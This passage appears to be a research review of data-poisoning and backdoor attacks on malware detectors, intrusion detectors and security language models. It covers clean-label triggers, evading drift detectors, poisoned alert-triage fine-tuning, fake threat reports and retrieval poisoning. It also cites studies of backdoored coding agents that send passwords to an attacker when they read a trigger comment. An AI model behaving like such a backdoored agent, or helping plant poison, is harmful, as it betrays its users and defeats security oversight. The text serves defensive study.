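The abstract describes this as a fall in detection from 99.23% to 0%, but in the body of the paper 99.23% is the hit rate of a defence against a different attack, so it is not a reliable starting point. Accuracy on ordinary test files fell by less than one percentage point even at the highest doses, but poisoning 8.7% of this training set takes about 52,000 files. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success in practice would take a few million uploads. They also altered real samples of the WannaCry ransomware, and a detector trained on 8% poisoned data then failed to catch them.

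Each attack targeted a single file, but the detector may have learned a rule that applies to other files. The researchers checked that it still caught malware that lacked the trigger. They did not report whether other malware carrying the trigger would pass.

### A trigger that protects only its owner

A malware author has no reason to help competitors, but a trigger that gets any malware past the detector could do that. It also changes the detector more than the author needs. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore looked for triggers that work only in combination with traits that one author's malware already shares (*Jigsaw Puzzle*, 2022; final version published 2023).

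To find such a trigger, the researchers alternated between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the detector. They rewarded triggers that made the chosen malware look harmless and penalised those that were large, made other malware look harmless, or made harmless apps look malicious. As in the earlier attacks, they poisoned the training data using only harmless apps with correct labels.

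The dataset held 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The poisoning ratio was 0.1%, or roughly 100 apps. Across ten target families, the detector missed between 74.2% and 97.9% of the chosen malware when it carried the trigger, and between 8.7% and 66.3% of other malware with the same trigger. For three of the families, the researchers repeated the test with code fragments from harmless apps, so the altered apps should keep working.

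| Target family | Chosen malware missed | Other malware missed | Chosen malware missed, working apps | Other malware missed, working apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

Putting the trigger into real code weakened the attack much less here than for Windows programs, probably because the fragments gave the researchers 2,171 usable features instead of 17. The trigger's selectivity depended on the malware family. Tencentprotect resembles other malware, so the trigger had little that was distinctive to combine with, and it also let half of the other malware through.

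An attacker who knew only 10% of the training data still succeeded 95.0% of the time for Mobisec, but only 49.4% for Tencentprotect. The researchers split the apps at random rather than by date, so the test and training files came from the same period. A real attacker would have to protect malware against a detector trained on older data, which may be harder or easier.

### Which harmless files carry the trigger

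In the two-feature example, the poison worked because the harmless files looked somewhat like malware. Research from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that this resemblance matters a great deal. Wang, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that attackers would do better with harmless files that resemble malware than with random ones. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, compared the two kinds of file on an old and a new dataset, using decision trees, the few features that an attacker could plausibly change, and a poisoning rate of 1%.

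Utomo and colleagues tested three types of trigger taken from Severi and colleagues. With randomly chosen harmless files, the triggers succeeded 47% to 78% of the time on the 2018 version of EMBER, but only 7% to 16% on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. With harmless files that resembled malware, the rates rose to 87% to 99% on the old data and 72% to 99% on the new. The simplest form of the attack therefore works poorly on the newer data, but a better choice of files makes it effective again. The comparison does not show why random files did so much worse on EMBER2024, which differs from the older dataset in its features and size as well as its age. Utomo and colleagues worked with rows of features and did not build any altered programs.

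An attacker who lacks enough suitable files can make them. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered harmless programs until a detector gave them high maliciousness scores. They targeted the raw-byte network MalConv and its successor, MalConvGCG, and fine-tuned published versions of each on 32,000 newer files, 320 of them poisoned. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, which takes less time than starting again.

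With a plain trigger in unaltered harmless files, the attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time against MalConv and 9.6% against MalConvGCG. Altering the files first raised the success rate to 65–73% against MalConv, depending on where they were altered, but only to about 14% against MalConvGCG. The MalConv results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. But with a trigger from earlier research that was designed to mislead detectors by itself, the success rate against MalConvGCG rose from 64.6% to over 99%.

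These alterations could have spoiled the attack by causing the harmless files to be labelled malicious. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of them to VirusTotal, where each file received about 0.5 detections on average and only 1% received five or more. Most would therefore keep their harmless label under a threshold of four or five detections, but some would fail a rule that allows none. The attacker also needs to see the detector's numerical scores while altering the files, but many products show only a verdict.

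### Network traffic

Network attack detectors learn from traffic, so anyone who can send traffic to a monitored network may be able to add to their training data without involving antivirus engines. Many of these detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and treat the rest as suspicious, so an attacker's traffic counts as normal if it raises no alarm.

The idea of poisoning with correct labels comes from this field. Severi and colleagues trace it to Newsome and colleagues, who in 2006 studied systems that automatically write signatures for computer worms. In their "red herring" attack, the attacker puts irrelevant features into worms that the system will learn from. The system includes those features in its signature, and the attacker then escapes detection by leaving them out of later worms. Every label is correct, because the altered worms are still worms. With a backdoor, the attacker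 instead escapes detection by adding a feature.

Kloft and Laskov worked out in 2010 how far an attacker can push a detector that keeps updating its picture of normal traffic. A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a detector accepts traffic within a distance r of the average of n past observations, and updates the average after each new one. The attacker keeps sending harmless traffic right at the edge of the accepted range. After k such observations, the average has moved by

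```
r × ln((n + k) / n)    if all past traffic counts equally
r × k / n              if each new observation has a fixed weight of 1/n
```

With n = 1,000, moving the average by 3r takes about 19,000 observations under the first rule and 3,000 under the second. Ordinary traffic would pull the average back, so a real attack would need more. The second rule gives new traffic a fixed weight, which lets the detector keep up with changes in normal use, but a detector that adapts faster also takes less traffic to steer.

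### Retraining and drift detectors

Malware detectors face a similar trade-off when vendors retrain them. Each new model can learn the backdoor again if the poisoned files stay in the collection, but the backdoor weakens if the vendor finds malware with the trigger and adds it with the right label. In the two-feature example, the old boundary gave 20 errors on the poisoned files, and the new one gave three on the existing malware. Once the vendor has added 18 malicious files with v = 1 and s between 6 and 8, the new boundary gives 21 errors, more than the old one's 20, so training moves the boundary back.

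Training on more samples of the same malware without the trigger helps less. *Jigsaw Puzzle* trained the detector on about two thirds of the target family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious and without the trigger. The attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time for each of the three families tested.

Some systems add a drift detector, which looks for files unlike those in the training set. Analysts examine the most unusual ones, and the vendor adds them to the next training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on this combination at the University of Toronto. Let f(x) be the classifier's verdict on file x, D(x) a score that is higher for more unusual files, and D_k the score of the kth most unusual file that month. Malware x gets through only if

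```
f(x) = harmless    and    D(x) < D_k
```

To get through, malware must both fool the classifier and stay off the list of files that analysts examine, because an analyst who examines the file will recognise the malware and block it, whatever the classifier's verdict. In most of the experiments, analysts could examine 500 files. The combined success rate cannot exceed the lower of the two rates. If 95% of an attacker's malware fools the classifier and 40% stays off the analysts' list, between 35% and 40% gets through.

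The attacker now has two conflicting goals. The poisoned files must look unusual enough for the vendor to add them to the training set, but later malware with the same trigger must look ordinary. Retraining on the poisoned files can help with the second goal by making the trigger less unusual.

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. Training also groups files of the same class together. A file's score for a class is |d − m| / (b × m), where d is the file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance of that class's training files, and b is a constant. CADE takes the lower of the scores for the harmless and malicious classes. Transcendent checks whether a file is typical of its predicted class and untypical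 of the other one.

The attacker knew 10% of the training files and used them to build a substitute model. The researchers used the BODMAS dataset and a collection of Android apps to simulate one round of retraining in which all the added files were poisoned. They did not test repeated rounds, or rounds in which other unusual files might be chosen for the training set instead of the poisoned ones.

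In the BODMAS experiment, the attack with 100 poisoned files succeeded against the classifier alone 87.1% to 100% of the time, depending on the substitute model. Little of this success was due to the poison, since the same changes to the malware fooled an unpoisoned classifier 95.6% to 100% of the time. When the changes were a quarter as large, 1,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from 77.7% to 85.5% for one substitute model and lowered it from 78.5% to 73.7% for another.

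When the attack had to get past both the classifier and the drift detector, adding more poison sometimes made it less successful. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder, which has to keep the poisoned files far enough apart to rebuild each one. There is limited room near the centre of the harmless class, so the autoencoder places files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger also ends up further out, which makes it more likely to reach an analyst.

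The measured distances partly support this explanation. In the smaller of two autoencoders trained on BODMAS, malware with one trigger was on average 1.15 from the harmless centre with 100 poisoned files and 2.33 with 1,000. In the larger autoencoder, which has more room, the average distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. But for a trigger designed on an ordinary neural network, the distance in the smaller autoencoder also fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67, so lack of room does not push every trigger outwards.

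## Poisoned fine-tuning data in language models used for security

Security teams also use language models, which read alerts, code and reports as text. Vendors can fine-tune these models on labelled examples, and an attacker who gets bad examples into the fine-tuning data can teach a model to call certain attacks safe. Researchers have tried this mostly on small models, some of which were poor detectors even before poisoning.

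### What the models do and what they learn from

Security teams use language models to sort alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a team that can discard about 90% of its alerts and uses a language model to cut thousands of them to a few hundred. Other models judge whether an email is phishing. Some, such as LogBERT and LogLLM, look for anomalies in system logs; both are cited in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Models also extract facts about attackers and their methods from threat reports. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that fetches reports from VirusTotal and the security company CrowdStrike to match a new incident with earlier ones.

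Models that look for vulnerable code often learn from public datasets. BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul contain C and C++ functions from real projects, each labelled as vulnerable or not. According to *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), BigVul and DiverseVul contain wrong labels and some overlap between training and test data, which PrimeVul's creators reduced through manual curation and stricter removal of duplicates. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), the best version of Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 0.97 on BigVul but 0.77 on PrimeVul.

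Other security work has its own datasets. For example, the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites AttackQA as a resource for fine-tuned models that assist security staff. Some teams give a general model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. They have no fine-tuning data of their own to protect, but they still depend on whoever trained the model.

### A model that clears one user's alerts

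Karlsen and Eilertsen used the user name Alice as the marker. They wrote 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious processes, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, each with a user name, a line of text and a label. They then added 100 malicious alerts from Alice labelled "benign", which made the poisoning ratio about 9%. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen3 4B on nine tenths of the alerts, penalising only errors in the final label, and tested the models on 100 more malicious alerts from Alice.

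The training set held roughly 765 harmless alerts, 135 correctly labelled malicious ones and 90 poisoned ones, which were malicious but labelled harmless. If the poisoned alerts have the same kinds of text as the other malicious ones, a model that ignores names cannot match the labels for both groups. A model can match both by calling every alert from Alice harmless and judging the rest by their text, so training favours this rule. But a model that simply calls every alert harmless still gets 855 of the 990 labels right, or 86%.

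| Version of the model | Llama, accuracy | Llama, Alice's attacks cleared | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, Alice's attacks cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models contain a perfect backdoor, but the figures fit at least as well if those models simply labelled every alert harmless. The accuracy of the original Qwen model and that of the poisoned models add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labelled every alert harmless. The paper does not report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so it does not establish that they missed attacks from Alice in particular. Qwen also labelled 71% of Alice's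 attacks harmless after clean fine-tuning, so the poisoning can account for at most 29 percentage points of the poisoned models' miss rate.

In the scenario, the team adopts the poisoned model because it beats the original on a benchmark. A team that had fine-tuned its own clean copy of Llama would have seen accuracy fall by 13 points, and might have investigated. Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that the alerts were also much simpler and more uniform than real ones.

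An attacker might be able to poison the data without false labels. They could repeatedly trigger harmless alerts under one user name and get analysts to correctly label them as harmless. A model might then learn to associate that name with harmless alerts. This would be a clean-label attack like those on malware detectors, but Karlsen and Eilertsen did not test it.

### Vulnerable code and system logs

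Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment on code in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model for source code, on 21,854 functions from Devign, a public vulnerability dataset. They poisoned the data by adding a trigger to vulnerable functions, without changing what the code does, and relabeling those functions "not vulnerable". A poisoning ratio of 0.5% is about 109 functions, and 0.1% is about 22. They compared the poisoned models with clean ones on the same triggered inputs.

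The table shows the percentage of vulnerable functions containing the trigger that the model missed when the researchers chose the poisoned functions at random. The last column, calculated from the researchers' averages, gives a lower bound on the share of functions caught by the clean model that the poisoned model missed.

| Type of trigger | Clean model | 0.1% poison | 0.5% poison | Newly missed at 0.5%, at least |
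|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement that never runs | 56.7 | 60.6 | 92.9 | 83% |
| Varying statement that never runs | 55.8 | 58.3 | 90.3 | 78% |
| Check that always passes | 50.8 | 57.4 | 98.3 | 96% |
| Renamed function | 63.4 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 98% |
| Rewritten number | 58.1 | 53.8 | 84.5 | 63% |

The attack worked at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and accuracy on clean code stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 63.1%. But 63.1% is low for a yes-or-no question, and someone who wanted to hide a vulnerability from this detector already had a better than even chance of succeeding without poisoning. The attack success rates of 85% to 99% therefore overstate what the attacker gained.

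Lee and colleagues also looked for the most useful functions to poison. They measured how much the trigger itself moved a model towards the attacker's answer, and kept the functions where it had the largest effect. At 0.1% poison, this selection raised the success rate of the first trigger in the table from 60.6% to 70.7% and that of the second from 58.3% to 73.9%. In tests at a higher ratio, using a different model from the victim's to choose the functions lowered the success rate by at most three percentage points.

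Their code repair test avoids the problem of a weak starting point. The model had to write a corrected function, and the attacker wanted one particular faulty patch that a clean model would practically never produce. When 0.3% of the training examples were poisoned (about 140 of 46,680), attacks using random selection succeeded 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the trigger. At 0.2%, the average success rate fell to between 48% and 73%, and results varied widely between runs.

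The attacker in these experiments can add false labels directly, which is harder when antivirus engines assign the labels. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, suggests that an attacker could add false labels by uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, or by bribing the people a company pays to label its data.

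Poisoning the dataset may not be enough to backdoor a model that analyzes logs. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) presents an attack that hides abnormal entries from models that learn what normal sequences of events look like. The attack adds two objectives to the training process, so it seems to require control over how the model is trained as well as over the data.

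### Fabricated threat reports

Threat reports usually come without a scanner's verdict, so a false one only has to convince its readers. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested this in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* with GPT-2, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups, then had it continue real texts from their first sentences. Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience judged real and fabricated texts without looking anything up.

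The experts accepted 220 of 280 fabricated texts as true (79%) and 206 of 280 real ones (74%). The paper gives their overall accuracy as 36.8%, but its counts give 47.5%, close to guessing. So even a weak model could write false reports that experts accepted about as often as real ones, at least when the experts could not check the facts.

Ranade and colleagues then fed a fabricated text about the SolarWinds hack, a major 2020 attack through a software supplier, into a system that turns reports into a searchable database. Afterwards, the database listed invented attack methods next to real ones. They argue that such errors could spread to detectors that learn from the database, but they did not test this by retraining a detector.

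Getting a false text into training data may take more effort than writing it. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025) considers a system that collects security news from Twitter, where a small classifier picks out relevant posts and analysts review them. A fabricated post has to fool both the classifier and the analysts to become a training example, so the study rates poisoning as harder than flooding the system with false posts. The study's fabricated posts only sound as if they were about security. A classifier trained on them would mainly raise more false alarms, though analysts busy with those could overlook a real threat.

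False documents can also mislead a model without entering its training data. Many systems search a collection of reports for each question and pass the closest matches to the model, so an attacker can plant a document for the search to find. Jia and colleagues point out that this is easiest for new threats, which have few genuine reports. For one of their five test questions on hacking groups, the search returned only false documents. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) applies the same idea to a system that explains network attacks, and *ARBITRA* (2026) considers attackers who alter reports before a model extracts attack methods from them. Removing the false document stops these attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a backdoor learned in fine-tuning, by contrast, stays in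 the model and needs no planted document.

Unpoisoned models also make mistakes on threat reports. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that they confuse the attack a report describes with other attacks it mentions in passing. Researchers who report only a poisoned model's errors would count such mistakes as successes for the attacker.

### Backdoors inherited from a base model

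Few companies train a language model from scratch. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, which another company had trained. A security vendor that does the same starts with any backdoors in the base model, then usually trains the model further on its own clean data.

A short calculation shows why that may not remove a backdoor. Let L_b be the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. Let g_b be the gradient of L_b, the direction in which the model's parameters θ would have to move to raise it fastest, and g_c the gradient of the loss on the vendor's clean data. One small training step of size η moves the parameters against g_c, so

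```
L_b(θ − η g_c)  ≈  L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)
```

The backdoor weakens only if g_b · g_c is negative, that is, when learning the clean task pushes the model away from the attacker's output. If the product is near zero, as it can be when the clean data lacks the trigger, the step hardly affects the backdoor. By the same formula, a backdoor that starts with a very low loss can survive more steps.

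In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to study coding agents, which are language models that edit and run programs. Their backdoored agents sent passwords and keys to the attacker when they read a certain comment in the code. The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean examples and trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. They also tested a version of the backdoor strengthened beforehand to survive this training. The table shows the attack success rate in 100 tests per model.

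| Model size (parameters) | Original backdoor, before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the original backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Changes of one or two points represent only one or two test cases, so they are not meaningful. The backdoored 30-billion-parameter model solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean original, so a buyer who ran that benchmark would have noticed a problem. Poisoning does not always reduce performance this much. In *SilentCall* (2026), poisoned agents with 8 billion parameters matched the original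 model's average over 18 benchmarks, though those with 4 billion trailed by about six points.

Other backdoors survived clean training better. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), attack success stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Heavier poisoning does not explain the difference, because a quarter to a half of the original training examples were poisoned in that study, compared with half in Zhan and colleagues' study. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. It still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor.

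Training aimed at backdoors removes them more effectively than ordinary clean training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in already backdoored agents to try to overwrite the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. When the researchers then trained the agents to ignore the second trigger, nearly all the remaining original backdoors disappeared.

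When vendors share a poisoned fine-tuning set, each one trains the attacker's rule into its own model, even if its base model is clean. Because fine-tuning is the last stage of training, there may be no later clean training to weaken the backdoor. Backdoors can also spread through adapters, which are small files of extra parameters that users download and add to a model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research in which malicious adapters kept their backdoor after users merged them with harmless ones.

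None of these experiments on inheritance used a security product. The agents in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues learned to take a harmful action that their ordinary work never required. An alert classifier with a backdoor would instead give the verdict "safe", which is also the right answer for most alerts. Clean fine-tuning on alerts trains the model to give that verdict, so it might weaken the backdoor faster, or it might leave it intact because no clean alert contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in general models of different sizes, but those models did not classify attacks either. To learn whether a backdoor survives in an alert classifier, researchers would need to fine-tune a backdoored base model on real alerts and report how many attacks it misses with and without the trigger, alongside the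 same figures for a clean model.

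## How little poisoned data is enough

Severi and colleagues planted a reliable backdoor by poisoning 6,000 of 600,000 training files, or 1%. If success depends on the share of poisoned files, larger collections are harder to attack, and a vendor with 20 million files would have to take in 200,000 poisoned ones. The same 6,000 might be enough against any vendor if success depends on the number instead. Experiments on language models mostly suggest that the number matters more than the share, although the number needed varies with what the model has to learn. Most of the malware studies cannot settle the question because they did not vary the amount of clean training data.

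### Language models trained from scratch

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, and they trained three models for each.

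Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A text in which every token is as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options has a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

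With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the share of poisoned text was tiny:

```
250 documents × 1,680 tokens each  =  420,000 poisoned tokens
420,000 / 260,000,000,000          =  0.0000016  =  0.00016%
```

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text. The share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, and the attack still worked. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

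The timing of the backdoor also suggests that the number of poisoned documents is what matters. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of each model's progress. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the output began to deteriorate after 20% to 25% of training, when the models had read 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, the three larger models reached that point after about 45% to 60% of training, when they had read 110 to 150. The smallest model took until about 75%, or nearly 190 poisoned documents, and its output deteriorated less. The number needed was therefore only roughly constant, and the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

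In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tried to make Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its training from a copy saved halfway through and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had read. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when there were many in each batch, the group of samples a model processes before each update of its parameters. The researchers suspect that the attack requires a certain number of updates that include poisoned samples.

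They also tested whether earlier clean training protects a model. They took three saved versions of Pythia, trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and trained each further only on poisoned samples. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250, but the number did not depend on the amount of earlier clean training.

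### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one weight for the trigger, which starts at zero. Each poisoned sample raises it by 0.02, and samples without the trigger don't change it. If the backdoor works once the weight reaches 4, the attacker needs 200 poisoned samples, whether the model is trained on a thousand clean samples or a billion. Clean samples that contain the trigger would lower the weight. Real models share parameters between tasks, so other clean data can also weaken a backdoor, though often slowly.

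Malware detectors may behave differently, because their clean data is more likely to contain something like the trigger. In the two-feature example from the discussion of hidden triggers, 20 poisoned files outweighed three malicious files with the same incidental property. A collection 20 times larger, from the same sources, would contain about 60 such malicious files, so 20 poisoned files would no longer be enough. They would still be enough if the property never occurred in malware. A larger collection therefore protects a vendor only if it adds correctly labelled malware that has the trigger or resembles the attacker's target.

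### Fine-tuning and later clean training

Fine-tuning took even fewer poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the language-switching backdoor. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, in which s is the attack success rate, n the size of the training set and m the number of poisoned examples:

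```
s = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

so   m = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ) / ln(1/0.9)
```

The required number of poisoned examples, m, grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises m by about 17%. The formula is less useful for estimating m itself. It gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments needed, probably because the published constant 0.9 is rounded. The 17% increase does not depend on that constant.

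The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who does not know a vendor's training settings therefore cannot know exactly how many poisoned examples are needed.

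The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the clean data they varied was harmless questions and answers, which give a model little reason to unlearn the backdoor. The experiment does not show what happens when extra clean data pairs the trigger with the right response.

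A backdoor is also easier to plant than to keep in place. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. In Pythia, further clean training weakened the backdoor slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few cases to say why. Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. A defender who does not know what the backdoor does would find it harder to choose such examples.

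The pretraining backdoors were also simple. They made the model produce gibberish or switch languages, which requires no judgment. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for harder goals such as writing vulnerable code. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get documents into the training data than to write enough of them.

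### Harder tasks need more poison

*SilentCall* tests a harder task, in which the backdoor must make a software agent add an action that leaks the user's credentials, but only when the system date falls in a certain year. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones in each run. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations passed this test, even when nearly half the training set was poisoned. Runs commonly passed once they included about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

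The paper concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. Its results by share are less clear-cut:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Runs with an installed backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Success rises with the share, apart from one dip based on only 17 runs, partly because runs with more poisoned conversations usually also had a higher share. The failures with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations are better evidence, since a high share alone did not produce a backdoor there. But the researchers trained for two passes over each dataset, so the model received fewer updates on small datasets, which may have contributed to those failures.

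The attack's success also depended on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which runs had learned the backdoor. An attacker who poisons someone else's training data gets only one run each time the model is retrained.

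The share of poisoned conversations did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. With the smallest clean dataset, the median installed backdoor fired on 94% of requests without the trigger, which any user would notice. Clean data therefore did little to prevent the backdoor, but it trained the model to limit the backdoor to requests with the trigger.

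A change of language took 50 to 90 examples and a hidden action took about 1,000, which suggests that the required number depends on the task. The two experiments also differed in model, training method and definition of success, so the task may not explain the whole gap. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly by varying how many text strings, from one to ten, had to appear together to set off the backdoor. With nine strings, the model had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples in some training runs, and with ten, it had not in most. One likely reason is that ten strings have 1,023 incomplete combinations, and the model has to learn that none of them should set off the backdoor.

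### How strong the trigger has to be

An attacker with less poisoned data may need a more conspicuous trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out this trade-off for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data forms two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. Later, the attacker moves a test point in the same way and hopes that the model will misclassify it. If the classes are equally large, the poisoned fraction of the whole training set is π/2.

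A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When π is small, the poison changes the weight along the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger then moves a test point by α, so the score changes in proportion to πα².

The second model can also learn a feature, by squaring a combination of the inputs that it has adapted to the data. The poison gives this squared term a coefficient proportional to πα². On a test point with the trigger, the squared feature itself is proportional to α², so the score changes in proportion to πα⁴. For the attack to keep the same strength as π shrinks, α has to grow:

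```
linear model:            π α² constant,   so  α ∝ π^(−1/2)
feature-learning model:  π α⁴ constant,   so  α ∝ π^(−1/4)
```

An attacker with one hundredth as much poison needs a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the model that learns features. The paper's formulas for small π also give actual trigger strengths. In the table below, the clean model is right 93% of the time and the attack has to succeed 90% of the time. Strengths are in units of the ordinary spread of the data within a class.

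| Poisoned fraction π | Trigger strength, linear model | Trigger strength, feature-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 250.7 | 18.8 |

The same analysis helps explain why a backdoor is hard to detect from accuracy. In both models, the poison's main effect on clean data is to make one class slightly easier to classify and the other slightly harder, by equal amounts. These changes cancel in the average, leaving an effect proportional to π², which is very small when π is small.

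Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found, but the result alone does not imply a constant number. If the clean data grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the poisoned share π falls by a factor of about 20. The trigger would then have to be 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times as strong, and about 4.5 times as strong against a linear model. The language-model experiments used the same trigger phrase for every size. With a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas require a fixed poisoned share, so the number of poisoned samples would have to grow in proportion to the data.

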